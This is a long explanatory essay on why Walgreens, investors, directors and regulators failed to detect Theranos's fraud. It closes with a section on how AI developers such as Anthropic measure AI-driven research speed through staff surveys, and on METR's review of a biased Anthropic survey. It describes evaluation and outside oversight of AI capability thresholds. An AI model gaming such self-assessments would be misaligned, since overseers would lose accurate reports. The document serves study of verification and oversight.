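Daniel Mosley, a former partner at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, invested in October 2014. He relied on documents, and wrote that the most extensive evidence on the technology's reliability was "a study report prepared by Pfizer". He was right to look for an assessment from a large company with expertise and no obvious reason to flatter Theranos, but he accepted the Pfizer logo as proof that Pfizer had written the report. Even a genuine Pfizer report could have provided little evidence about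 the tests on sale at Walgreens, because Pfizer's dealings with Theranos had effectively ended five years before those tests launched.

Holmes's lawyers note that investors had to declare substantial experience in private deals and accept that their investments were "highly speculative". That declaration covers the risk that a promising device will disappoint, but it does not oblige investors to assume that the seller has put another company's logo on her own report. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding both Mosley and Grossman's fund.

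### Why partners did not insist

Walgreens worried that a competitor, perhaps CVS, would sign with Theranos first. Its chief financial officer wanted to "move extremely fast", according to the patients' lawyers, and BioSpace's *Walgreens' Execs Ignored Doubts in Theranos' Technology in Fear of Deal Crumbling* reports the same motive. Theranos could use this fear without making a threat, because anyone who demanded a laboratory visit had to consider that a less demanding rival might sign instead.

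Walgreens did not always give in to the fear of losing Theranos to a competitor. In June 2011 it postponed the launch until Theranos had suitable regulatory approval. But it did not insist in the same way on a successful comparison with another laboratory.

The possible profit also made skepticism unwelcome. In February 2013 the chief financial officer wrote, "We need a profit rocket now". One executive told Hunter that he too was concerned about whether the technology was ready, but that Walgreens had to assume it would become real, perhaps with Walgreens' help. Under that assumption, a bad test result would only have shown that Theranos needed more time.

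Putting off the test was also easy to justify at first. Walgreens says that its 2010 contract did not commit it to a launch and that it paid nothing under the contract. The contract gave it an exclusive chance to keep evaluating Theranos. The stakes were much higher by June 2012, when Walgreens agreed to buy a $40 million convertible note and pay a $100 million "innovation fee". A day of parallel testing would have cost very little by comparison, but according to the patients' lawyers, Walgreens did no further technical checks before signing.

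### A record for each endorsement

Someone weighing a list of endorsements can give each one a page and fill in four entries before deciding how much it is worth.

| Entry | What to write down | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | The person or laboratory that ran the test | Call them, using contact details from somewhere other than the company |
| Sample | Whose blood it was, how many samples there were, who chose them and which machine ran them | Ask the tester for the records |
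| Comparison method | The reference method, and how large an error would have counted as a failure | Ask for every pair of results, including the bad ones |
| Publication | Who could release the results without the company's permission | Read the agreement between the tester and the company |

If the "tester" only reviewed data, the next step is to find whoever produced the data and start a new page. The data in the 2010 Hopkins report came from Theranos. Several endorsements that trace back to the same test count as one.

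Hunter's plan would have filled in most of the page. Stanford Hospital would have used its usual method to measure vitamin D in blood drawn that day from two men, and Hunter could have reported the results to Walgreens, though perhaps not to the public. With only two samples, a device that gets one result in five badly wrong would still get both right 64% of the time, so a good result would have been a reason to arrange a larger test.

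A company that controls publication can release the good results and withhold the bad ones, so the publication entry matters even though it doesn't measure accuracy. Pfizer had rejected Theranos's report by the end of 2008, but Holmes was still sending investors a favorable version with Pfizer's logo on it in 2014.

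## Asking what the board could see and do

Walgreens cited the famous names on Theranos's board as one reason for going ahead with the launch. Well-known directors reassure outsiders, who assume that such people looked into the company before joining it. A board is also supposed to control management, by demanding information and by appointing and dismissing the chief executive, but Theranos's board exercised very little control.

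### Who sat on the board

The board had twelve members in October 2015, when Reingold (2015), in *Theranos’ board*, went through their backgrounds.

| Background | Directors |
|---|---|
| Cabinet | George Shultz and Henry Kissinger (secretaries of state), William Perry (secretary of defense) |
| Senate | Sam Nunn, Bill Frist |
| Military | James Mattis (Marine general), Gary Roughead (Navy admiral) |
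| Business | Dick Kovacevich (Wells Fargo), Riley Bechtel (Bechtel) |
| Public health | William Foege |
| Theranos management | Elizabeth Holmes, Sunny Balwani |

Only two of the ten outside directors had worked in medicine. Frist was a heart-transplant surgeon who still had his license, and Foege was a retired epidemiologist who had directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Surgeons and epidemiologists use blood test results, but checking the analyzers that produce them is a different job. Reingold also noted that no director had formal auditing expertise. Theranos replied that it had Foege, Frist and a separate medical advisory board.

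Holmes met George Shultz in July 2011, at a ten-minute appointment that lasted two and a half hours. He joined the board that month, impressed by what he called her "purity of motivation". Three years later, Parloff (2014) suggested in *A singular board at Theranos* that it might be the "most illustrious board in U.S. corporate history". By then, Shultz had introduced nearly all the other outside directors to the company. His grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, described an "enormous transfer of credibility" in an interview with the podcast host Guy Kawasaki. An outsider impressed by the board's ten eminent names was therefore relying largely on George Shultz's judgment.

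A director's presence on a board is evidence that the company's device works only if the director would have refused to join had it failed. Mattis meant to apply this standard. While still in uniform, he proposed comparing the device side by side with the analyzers already on large naval vessels, according to Good Morning America. "Before I put my reputation on the line… I wanted to know it worked," he testified, as quoted in O'Brien and Iyengar's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos*. The comparison never took place. Mattis retired in 2013 and joined the board anyway, so his presence on it was not evidence of how well the device tested blood.

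Tyler Shultz recalls that Theranos's website claimed its devices were in use on battlefields in Afghanistan and attributed a quotation about this to Mattis. The claim was false, as Mattis later testified, but investors would have had strong reason to trust his word on the subject.

### Who held the votes

Shareholders elect directors, and directors choose the chief executive. If the chief executive holds most of the shareholder votes, the directors can't dismiss her unless she lets them.

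The SEC alleged that Holmes expected new fundraising to dilute her ownership and, in early 2014, persuaded the board and shareholders to create a second class of stock. Only Holmes could have the new Class B shares, which carried 100 votes each, while everyone else's shares carried one. Shareholders had only a few days to consider the change. Afterwards Holmes owned just over half the shares and had over 99% of the votes.

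If p is the fraction of all shares that she owned, and all of hers were Class B, then

her share of the votes = 100p / (100p + 1 − p)

With 51% of the shares and 100 votes for each of them, Holmes had 5,100 of every 5,149 votes, or about 99%. She already had a majority at one vote per share, so the change mattered mainly if the company later issued more shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 51. If it sells ten new shares to investors, her stake falls to 46% and she can be outvoted. With 100 votes for each of her shares, she would still have almost 99% of the votes, and she would keep her majority until she owned less than about 1% of the company.

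In MedCity News' *Did Elizabeth Holmes take away too much power from Theranos shareholders?*, Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, says that if directors want to fire such a chief executive, "the CEO can replace the board before that happens." One shareholder told a Forbes columnist that he or she had never signed a consent form. Theranos answered that Holmes already had a controlling stake, that it had fully informed shareholders, and that the change required approval from a majority of the stock held by people independent of her. It did not dispute the 100 votes. Because the SEC settled the case, no court decided whether shareholders had enough time or information.

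California Healthline's *While Theranos’ Board Can Give Advice* summarizes a New York Times report that founder control was common in Silicon Valley and often left boards with little real power, even over who ran the company. Some founders with such control build good products, so founder control is a poor sign of fraud, but it does mean that investors can't count on the board to stop fraud.

### The attempt to replace Holmes in 2008

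An earlier board came close to removing Holmes after two would-be whistleblowers complained in 2008 that her revenue projections were inflated. The directors wanted the company "to be led by an adult", as Carreyrou put it in a talk at Stanford's business school (Waikar, 2018). They considered hiring a more experienced chief executive, but Holmes talked them out of it.

Donald Lucas, a venture capitalist in his late seventies when he invested, chaired the earlier board. Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos* (2019), in its account of Carreyrou's book, reports that he "doted on Elizabeth" and treated her like a granddaughter. Another early director, Avie Tevanian, had worked for Steve Jobs and asked hard questions about the product. He told ABC's "Nightline" that he had expected problems in an unfinished device, but that "it never got any better". Holmes began to ignore him, and then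 Lucas asked him to resign, Good Morning America reports.

Carreyrou called the later, more famous board "make-believe" because Holmes controlled the votes, which is fair in that the board could not dismiss her. But the earlier directors seem to have had both the power to replace her and a specific complaint about false numbers, and they still let her stay. To use that power, directors also have to be willing to believe bad news about someone they like.

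The later directors also had some leverage that did not depend on votes, because Theranos needed their reputations. A public resignation by Kissinger or George Shultz would have alarmed investors far more than an anonymous complaint. Tyler Shultz says he urged his grandfather George to "lead the way for the board to do the right thing" and told him he could still get his friends out, but George refused.

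### What Holmes told the directors

Mattis attended his first board meeting in October 2013, a month after the Walgreens launch. Holmes, who ran the meeting, said her device could perform more than 2,000 tests and repeated what she had told Walgreens about validation by drug companies, according to KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*. One of the presentation's 89 slides, titled "Validation of Theranos", quoted the phrase "novel and sound" from the 2010 Johns Hopkins review. At the time of the meeting, the Edison had apparently not yet run any tests for patients.

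Holmes showed Mattis slides with third-party endorsements, which she was also showing to investors. Mattis said the slides persuaded him because "it wasn't just Elizabeth talking about it", but he was hearing about the third parties from her.

Mattis also assumed that "Theranos results" came from a Theranos machine. He testified that knowing the company used other manufacturers' analyzers "would have tempered my enthusiasm significantly". Holmes's lawyer suggested that Mattis had known when he joined that the technology could run only a limited number of tests. Mattis answered that he had thought it was further along, because a device limited to a handful of tests would have been useless to the military.

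Mattis had no background in laboratory testing and had asked Holmes why she wanted him on the board. She said he could help build elite teams. He earned $150,000 a year as a director and received 500,000 stock options. He had also invested about $85,000 of his own money, which suggests he believed what he heard.

After the Wall Street Journal's report, Kovacevich, a retired banker, wrote to Holmes and the other directors to ask whether the blood tests ran on the Edison. Theranos had run no patient tests on the Edison since June, but Holmes replied that the company was moving from a "traditional laboratory framework" to an "FDA framework".

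Directors sometimes heard things that investors did not. The SEC alleged that Holmes told one director in June 2014 that she was thinking of ending the relationship with Safeway, then promised investors an expansion there a few months later.

### George Shultz and his grandson

George Shultz had a source inside the company that no other director had, Tyler Shultz, who had studied biology at Stanford and worked at Theranos for eight months. Tyler had looked inside the Edison and concluded that it only did what he could do by hand with a pipette. He also found that Theranos was running quality checks on commercial equipment instead of the Edison.

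Tyler took his concerns to his grandfather, George Shultz, who said Holmes had assured him that the company went "above and beyond all regulatory standards", according to NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022). Tyler told Kawasaki that on another occasion his grandfather, who was over ninety, cited his war service and his role in ending the Cold War, and said, "I know what I'm looking at, and I know this is real." These are Tyler's recollections of private conversations, but they fit what George Shultz later said under oath.

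He could have asked to see the records of failed controls, or to meet the laboratory director without Holmes in the room, but he accepted the assurances of the person his grandson was accusing. He did not change his mind until late 2018 or 2019, well after Theranos had threatened Tyler with lawsuits. In one of his last conversations with Tyler, according to CBS News' *I feel like I got my vindication*, he described watching a tearful Holmes tell an audience of sailors that her life's work would save service members' lives. He could not believe that anyone could lie to them so convincingly. He had first trusted the device because he admired Holmes's character, and he finally turned against her when he lost that admiration.

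### Advisers who understood laboratories

When critics complained that the board lacked medical knowledge, Theranos first responded by cutting it from twelve members to five in October 2015, which left no doctors on it. Fortune (2015) lists the five as Holmes, Balwani, Bechtel, Mattis and David Boies, the company's outside lawyer. Frist and Foege joined Kissinger and Shultz on a "board of counselors", which could only give advice. The remaining directors announced that they stood "wholeheartedly behind the management".

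The scientific and medical advisers Theranos named in April 2016 were much better suited to judging an analyzer. Five of the six new advisers had led or served on the board of the American Association for Clinical Chemistry, and four were professors of pathology or clinical chemistry (Parloff, 2016, *Theranos Adds Startlingly Well-Qualified Medical Board*). Theranos paid them and said they had access to any data.

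The scientific advisory board's members had limited access. Telecare Aware's *Unspinning the Theranos scientific advisory board communications spin* reports that they visited headquarters in three groups, for about a day each. They examined Edisons and looked at data the company showed them, but they did not visit a working laboratory. David Helfet, an orthopedic surgeon and co-chair of the group, still called the technology "a groundbreaking feat of science and engineering".

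Steven Spitalnik, who ran clinical laboratories at Columbia University's medical center, was more careful. He said he did not have enough information to judge whether the devices were ready for patients, or had been when Theranos was using them. KQED's *Theranos Turns to New Medical Advisers to Help Validate Technology* relayed his remark that eight hours of looking at data and asking questions was enough "to whet my appetite, but not to go beyond that". An investor could have learned more from this answer than from Helfet's praise, because it showed that a qualified person had looked at the evidence Theranos offered and found it insufficient.

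Company demonstrations could win over even a medical expert. Foege wrote that July that the visiting scientists had taken fingerstick tests and received "reliable results" (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Theranos Advisor Says Embattled Company Has 'Exciting Future Ahead'*). A few good results from a visit the company arranged could not outweigh its record. By then, Theranos had voided two years of Edison results, and federal regulators had announced that they would revoke its laboratory's license.

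In May 2016 Balwani left, and Theranos brought back Foege and Kovacevich as directors and added Fabrizio Bonanni, who had been in charge of quality and compliance at the drug company Amgen (Parloff, 2016, *Theranos Resignation Is a Major Bid for Atonement*). Bonanni had the kind of experience the board had needed before the Walgreens launch. Kwong doubted at the time that the enlarged board had the knowledge or power to oversee the company. By March 20, 2017, Theranos still had not commissioned an outside investigation into the allegations about its technology, according to Axios (2017).

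### How far directors can rely on management

Directors of a start-up usually meet a few times a year and depend on its executives for information. Theranos was incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. A director cannot rerun every experiment, and Holmes gave her directors false information. Professional investors who asked detailed questions also believed her.

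This defense works fairly well for Mattis in October 2013. It is weaker for George Shultz after an employee he knew well gave him a specific warning, because that warning called management's reports into question. It is weakest after October 2015, when the Wall Street Journal reported that most of the tests ran on other companies' machines.

Partner Fund Management's lawyers questioned several former directors under oath in 2017. Asked whether he had looked into the reports that Theranos was using existing technology, George Shultz said, "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Roughead had known that Theranos sometimes used outside analyzers, but even after learning from the press how extensive the practice was, he did not "ask [Holmes] directly" about the system, according to Bloomberg (2017). He also said he had no information showing whether the allegations were true (MedCity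 News, *Theranos board*), though a director is entitled to ask for it.

Theranos said the published excerpts misrepresented the record, and pointed out that none of the former directors questioned had said the company misled them. That hardly helps the directors, because a director who was not misled either knew the truth or never tried to find it out.

The board's lack of medical expertise explains less of this than critics suggested. Kovacevich asked which machine ran a test, a question that takes no medical training, but he had no way to get the answer from anyone other than Holmes.

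### When a board's presence is evidence

Someone weighing a company's claims about blood tests or an AI system can ask a director about the board's powers without asking for any trade secret.

**Can the board hire its own expert?** The expert should report to the directors and choose what to test. A good answer includes a name, a date and what the expert found. Spitalnik's visit would not have qualified, because Theranos arranged it and chose the data.

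One way to check whether the board sees raw results is to ask a director to describe the last bad one. Even a sound analyzer fails about one quality-control test in twenty, so a director who has never heard of a failure has been looking at presentation slides rather than the laboratory's records.

**Can it dismiss the chief executive?** This depends on who holds the votes, which an investor can usually work out from the company's charter. The SEC says the typical binder Theranos sent to investors included its incorporation documents. Daniel Mosley invested in October 2014, months after Theranos created its Class B shares, so he could probably have found the answer there. If the chief executive controls the votes, an investor can then ask whether any director has ever resigned over a disagreement, and what happened to the complaint. At Theranos, asking this would have led an investor to Tevanian.

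## Inspecting the laboratory

Walgreens, the investors and the directors had to ask Theranos for evidence, and Holmes chose what to show them. Federal inspectors could enter the laboratory, read its records and take away its license. They did not use these powers effectively until the second half of 2015, about two years after the launch at Walgreens.

### Two regulators and the gap between them

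CMS, which also runs the Medicare insurance program, licenses laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Its inspectors normally visit every two years to check that a laboratory has tested the accuracy and precision of its methods, that qualified people run the machines, and that staff act when a control fails. They do not approve a test before the laboratory sells it.

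The FDA regulates medical devices, including analyzers, test kits and blood-collection tubes. A manufacturer such as Siemens generally needs the agency's permission before selling a new analyzer to laboratories.

A test that a laboratory designs and uses itself falls between the two. The FDA maintained that it could regulate these "laboratory-developed tests" but for decades mostly chose not to. The Verge's *Theranos doesn't want its tech compared to other machines* (2015) explains that the category served research hospitals, which might adapt a commercial blood test to work on urine and would usually publish the results. Stephen Master, whom prosecutors later retained as their expert, said some companies had realized that the category was "sort of a shortcut". They could set up a certified laboratory and sell results without selling a device.

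Theranos's assays did not at first qualify as laboratory-developed tests, because the company planned to put miniLabs in Walgreens stores. According to the SEC's separate complaint against Balwani (2018), Walgreens executives warned in 2011 that this might require FDA approval for the device and a laboratory certificate for every store. The companies changed their contract in 2012 so that, until the approvals came, Theranos would take the samples to its own central laboratories and its machines would stay on its premises. Theranos could then describe its assays as laboratory-developed tests. In 2013 it also registered the nanotainer as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which is mostly exempt from FDA review.

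### What the FDA told Theranos

The FDA did not accept this arrangement. The SEC alleged that FDA representatives met Holmes and Balwani in late 2013 and throughout 2014 and also sent letters. The representatives did not believe that Theranos was offering laboratory-developed tests, and they said its analyzer and tests needed clearance or approval even if it never sold them. Holmes and Balwani agreed to submit every part of the technology but kept telling potential investors that Theranos was applying voluntarily.

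Brennan's *SEC Charges Theranos With Widespread Fraud* (2018) reports that the settled complaint against Holmes contains the same allegation. Prosecutors also claimed that the executives called FDA approval the industry's "gold standard" while knowing that the agency required a submission, according to FDLI's *United States v. Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani* (2023). Nguyen's appeal opinion does not list this among the alleged lies, so the convictions are not evidence that either jury accepted it.

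Theranos had a respectable legal argument that its tests did not need FDA approval. *Theranos Scrutiny Shows FDA's Murky Oversight Of Lab Tests* (Sundar, 2015) described the status of such tests as unclear, and even Carreyrou accepted in his first article that Theranos could start selling tests without approval because it did not sell the Edison. He added that the company had sought clearance for more than 120 tests "in an effort to be rigorous and transparent". An honest executive could have told investors that Theranos thought approval unnecessary and that the FDA disagreed. Investors would then have known that a regulator might stop the product.

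### Proficiency testing

Proficiency testing is the closest thing in laboratory regulation to a black-box test run by an outsider. An accredited organization sends laboratories samples to test several times a year and usually grades each laboratory's results against the average for laboratories using the same equipment.

For most tests, a laboratory receives five samples at a time and passes if at least four results are acceptable. This is a coarse check on random errors, since a machine that gets one result in five badly wrong would pass a round about 74% of the time. The check is much better at catching bias, because a machine that always reads far too high will get all five wrong.

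Federal rules require a laboratory to test these samples as it tests patients' samples, using its routine methods. According to internal emails that Carreyrou reviewed, Theranos split some of the samples between Edisons and other manufacturers' machines in early 2014. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer test. Former employees said the laboratory was routinely using the Edison to run all four tests on patients' samples.

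An employee asked Balwani whether to report the proficiency-testing results from the Edisons or those from the other machines. Balwani answered that he was "extremely irritated and frustrated by folks with no legal background taking legal positions", and that the samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees said he ordered the laboratory to report only the other machines' results. Theranos later told Carreyrou that it had never failed proficiency testing, but if the former employees were right, the results it reported came from machines made by Siemens and other manufacturers.

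Theranos objected to using the Edison because no other laboratory owned one, which left no peer group to grade it against, and because the preservatives in the samples could disturb its measurements. James Nichols, a pathologist at Vanderbilt University, told The Verge that some samples do give different results on different machines because of how they have been treated. He said other kinds can be compared across manufacturers, but few of those are whole blood.

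The company substituted an "alternative assessment", in which staff collected blood, ran it on a Theranos device and a commercial machine, and compared the results themselves. This is a sensible experiment, but no outsider chose the samples or saw a bad result before Theranos did. When the company wanted FDA clearance for its herpes test, it accepted 100 samples that the CDC had already characterized and sent its results back for checking. It could have looked for a similar arrangement for its vitamin D test.

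In March 2014 Theranos employee Tyler Shultz, using the name Colin Ramirez, described the practice to New York's public health laboratory. Stephanie Shulman, who ran the state's laboratory evaluation program, replied that it sounded like "a form of PT cheating". New York passed a formal complaint to CMS that spring. Meanwhile, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *State of Arizona v. Theranos, Inc*, Theranos was telling customers that continuous proficiency testing showed how reliable its tests were.

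### The inspection of December 2013

CMS had already inspected Theranos in December 2013. The Edisons were in a room called Normandy. At Holmes's trial, the former laboratory director Adam Rosendorff testified that Balwani let nobody enter or leave the room on inspection days, according to the Mountain View Voice. Holmes had written an email about the "path" the inspectors would take and how to "avoid areas that cannot be accessed". An employee replied that paper would cover the bulletin boards.

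Her lawyer suggested these were precautions to protect trade secrets. Rosendorff answered, "Who would pin trade secrets to a bulletin board?" But he agreed that he had not hidden Normandy and would have shown it to the inspectors if they had asked.

A CMS spokesperson later confirmed that the agency "did not inspect the Theranos proprietary technology", according to The Verge's *Theranos’ proprietary tech wasn’t vetted by federal inspectors for two years* (2015). Inspectors routinely skip equipment marked for research, because it produces no patient results, and The Verge could not tell whether the Edison had been marked this way. But Theranos's own list of tests shows that four had started running on the Edison in November 2013, so it was part of the laboratory that CMS had come to inspect.

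Theranos said it had "proactively briefed" CMS about its technology and let officials review validation reports. If so, the inspectors knew about a new kind of analyzer but did not go to see it. Nichols said an inspector would typically read the procedure and the validation data, then visit the instrument and talk to the people running it.

### The FDA and the blood container

FDA investigators arrived without warning at Theranos's sites in Newark and Palo Alto on August 25, 2015. The agency has never publicly explained why. The herpes device was not yet due for a routine inspection, and Mary Pendergast, a former deputy commissioner, told The Verge that "something made them want to inspect".

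The two reports, dated September 16, listed 14 problems in total, according to RAPS's *FDA Details Theranos Deficiencies in Two Form 483s*. The most damaging problem concerned the nanotainer. The investigators classified it as a Class II device, which meant that Theranos had been using an "uncleared medical device". Los Angeles Times' *Blood-testing firm Theranos faces Justice Department and SEC investigations* (2016) reports that Theranos had also shipped the tube across state lines. The FDA said the products in question had come off the market.

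Theranos collected its fingerstick samples in nanotainers whether an Edison or a modified analyzer would test them. It could argue that an assay was a laboratory-developed test, but it was much harder to say the same of a plastic tube sent from a pharmacy in Arizona to a laboratory in California. By challenging the tube, the FDA could stop nearly all the fingerstick tests without first settling who had authority over the analyzers. Theranos told The Verge that after the inspection it stopped using its own technology for every test except the one for herpes.

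### CMS finds immediate jeopardy

CMS also came unannounced that fall. Reuters' *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a former employee had complained in September that managers told laboratory staff to keep testing patients despite problems with the devices' accuracy. This matches the complaint that Erika Cheung made on her lawyer's advice. CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so the laboratory was due for an inspection anyway, but the inspectors also had a former employee's account of what was wrong.

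The inspectors finished their on-site work on November 20 and received the last important information on December 23. One inspector testified that she reported deficiencies to Balwani "every day" (Atkins, 2022, *Balwani Didn't Void Tests After Feds Flagged Issues, Jury Told*). On January 25, 2016, CMS notified Theranos of "immediate jeopardy", which means that a laboratory must correct its failures at once because they have caused serious harm or death, or are likely to.

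That finding concerned hematology, the study of blood cells and clotting, not the Edison, which could run only immunoassays. The problems included poor quality control on PT/INR, a clotting test doctors use to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and missing calibration records for the machines that count blood cells. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reports that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had serious deficiencies in hematology.

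The inspectors did examine the Edison's records and found that 29% of its quality control checks in October 2014 fell outside the company's own limits, according to Managed Care's *Federal Report*. Cheung had left six months earlier, but her estimate that one check in four failed roughly agrees with the inspectors' figure.

They also found that Theranos had no quality control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, about six months after it began testing patients. Staff had run controls, but there were no written rules for how many to run or what counted as a pass. Cheung worked at the company only during this period, which fits her testimony that nobody had defined an outlier.

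Theranos said in a statement that CMS had issued no findings on proficiency-testing "cheating" or on whether the company had improperly hidden its laboratory. That was a fair reply to anyone who claimed that CMS had confirmed those allegations, but the lack of findings did not clear the company, because an inspection report lists only the violations that inspectors can document. CMS did find fault with how Theranos handled proficiency tests on a commercial Siemens machine. In one round in 2014, four of Theranos's five results for troponin, a sign of heart damage, were unacceptable when compared with the results of all participating laboratories. Theranos had apparently judged them against its own range.

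### Why these inspections found more

Theranos could not prepare the building or the files for this inspection as it had in 2013. FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2015) records that from February to April 2014, staff in Palo Alto had used a hazard analysis, a study of how a device could harm someone. They did not approve it or enter it in the company's document system until August 26, 2015, the second day of the inspection. They drafted another document while the investigators were there. With a few weeks' notice, Theranos could have shown the investigators a complete file.

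The investigators could also compare dates in the original records, which a visitor looking at slides cannot do. In a letter of March 18, CMS (2016) pointed out that the validation report for one hormone-related test had taken effect in July 2014. Theranos began running the test on patients two weeks later, but the laboratory director did not sign the report until September 2015. A new quality log recorded a check on January 14, 2016, of material that did not arrive until January 18.

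Inspectors needed experience to see what was missing. The rules that Theranos showed them for validating Edison tests allowed a coefficient of variation (CV) of up to 15% when staff repeated a measurement. The version the company sent afterwards allowed 20%, and CMS asked why the limit had changed. Theranos also proposed to void Edison results only from periods when the CV exceeded 30%. Even without bias, a CV of 30% means a total error of about 50%. Within weeks, the company voided all of the device's results for 2014 and 2015.

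Theranos could not avoid the inspectors' questions by citing trade secrets. The inspectors could read its procedures in confidence, and CMS could penalize the company for an inadequate answer.

These advantages did little for patients in 2014, because CMS had the complaint from New York that spring but its inspectors did not return until late 2015.

### The sanctions

CMS rejected the company's plan to fix the laboratory, writing that it showed "a lack of understanding of the CLIA requirements". The agency proposed to revoke the Newark laboratory's certificate, stop Medicare payments and fine Theranos $10,000 a day. Revocation would bar the owners from running any laboratory for two years. CMS warned that Theranos could not avoid the penalties by closing the Newark laboratory.

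In July 2016 CMS announced the revocation and the ban on Holmes. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, CMS acted because patients were still in jeopardy and Theranos had neither made clear when it stopped using the inaccurate tests nor kept proper records of the results it had voided and corrected. Theranos stopped testing patients in Newark around July 7. It closed its remaining testing centers that October and then its second laboratory, in Scottsdale.

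The formal penalties ended up much smaller. Theranos appealed, and in April 2017 CMS agreed not to revoke its certificates and cut the fine to $30,000, according to Grant's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*. That equaled three days of the original daily fine. In return, the company agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years, and it closed before that period ended.

### The gap since Theranos

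In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated laboratory-developed tests as medical devices and phased in its requirements over four years. The agency argued that laboratories now sold complex tests to patients across the country, and that inaccurate tests could lead to the wrong treatment. Laboratories answered that the cost of review would drive useful tests off the market, especially those for rare diseases, and two of their associations sued.

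Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, not a device, and that Congress had provided for laboratory oversight through CLIA. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

CMS and the FDA therefore divide the work much as they did when Theranos opened at Walgreens. CMS inspects the laboratory, and the FDA does not generally review a laboratory-developed test before patients rely on it. A collection tube like the nanotainer is still a device. It is less clear how the ruling would apply to an analyzer that a company builds and uses only in its own laboratory. A new company could make Theranos's argument with more legal support than Theranos had, but it would still have to tell investors if the FDA disagreed.

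## How AI developers measure their own research speed

An AI developer has to use indirect measurements to estimate how much its research has sped up and how much of the speed-up AI caused. Two laboratories can test the same blood, but nobody can rerun a developer's past year without AI to see how much slower it would have gone. The developer makes most of the measurements itself, using data that outsiders do not have.

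Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report published with the model in April 2026, specifies that only acceleration caused by AI counts. Hiring more people or buying more computing power could also double the pace, even if AI contributed nothing to the speedup.

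| Evidence | What it measures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much more researchers think they produce with AI | The developer |
| Code output per engineer | How many lines each engineer adds to the company's code | The developer |
| Model scores | How quickly the models improve | The developer for unreleased models; anyone can test released ones |
| Account of causes | How much of a gain came from AI | The developer, in interviews and research records |

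### Staff surveys

In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with it as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports this result and says the true gain was probably somewhat lower.

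Respondents to such a poll have to estimate how fast they would have worked without AI, and people can get this badly wrong. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

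The slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved a great deal, but the gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust surveys. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that inexperience with AI explains part of the gap, and that explanation would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer tools. The second attempt began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Many others refused to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would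 take twenty by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. AI then saves a quarter of the total time. But if the programmer submits only the five tasks that AI does not help with, the trial shows no saving.

In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning programmers and 4% less among the new ones, though neither result ruled out the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken. A randomized trial is the best check on what people say in surveys, but such trials get harder to run as programmers come to depend on AI.

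A survey can also err in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR responded in May with its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 2% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

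Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic questioned those five again by direct message and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR noted that one participant had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic could have accurately reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

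Following up only with people who gave high answers is likely to lower the result and very unlikely to raise it. Theranos's laboratory introduced a similar bias when it deleted outliers only after a control had failed. Anthropic did disclose its follow-up, and METR, which saw summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. The wording also favored low answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The sample of 16 was small, too. If one in ten of all staff had thought the model qualified, a random sample of that size would have included none of them about 19% of the time.

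METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating research. Anthropic's survey would not have been enough. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it let METR publish it in full.

In its next survey, Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, but this time it did not hold one. Unadjusted answers like these are easier to interpret, especially if the developer also publishes the questionnaire and says how it chose the respondents.

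### Code output per engineer

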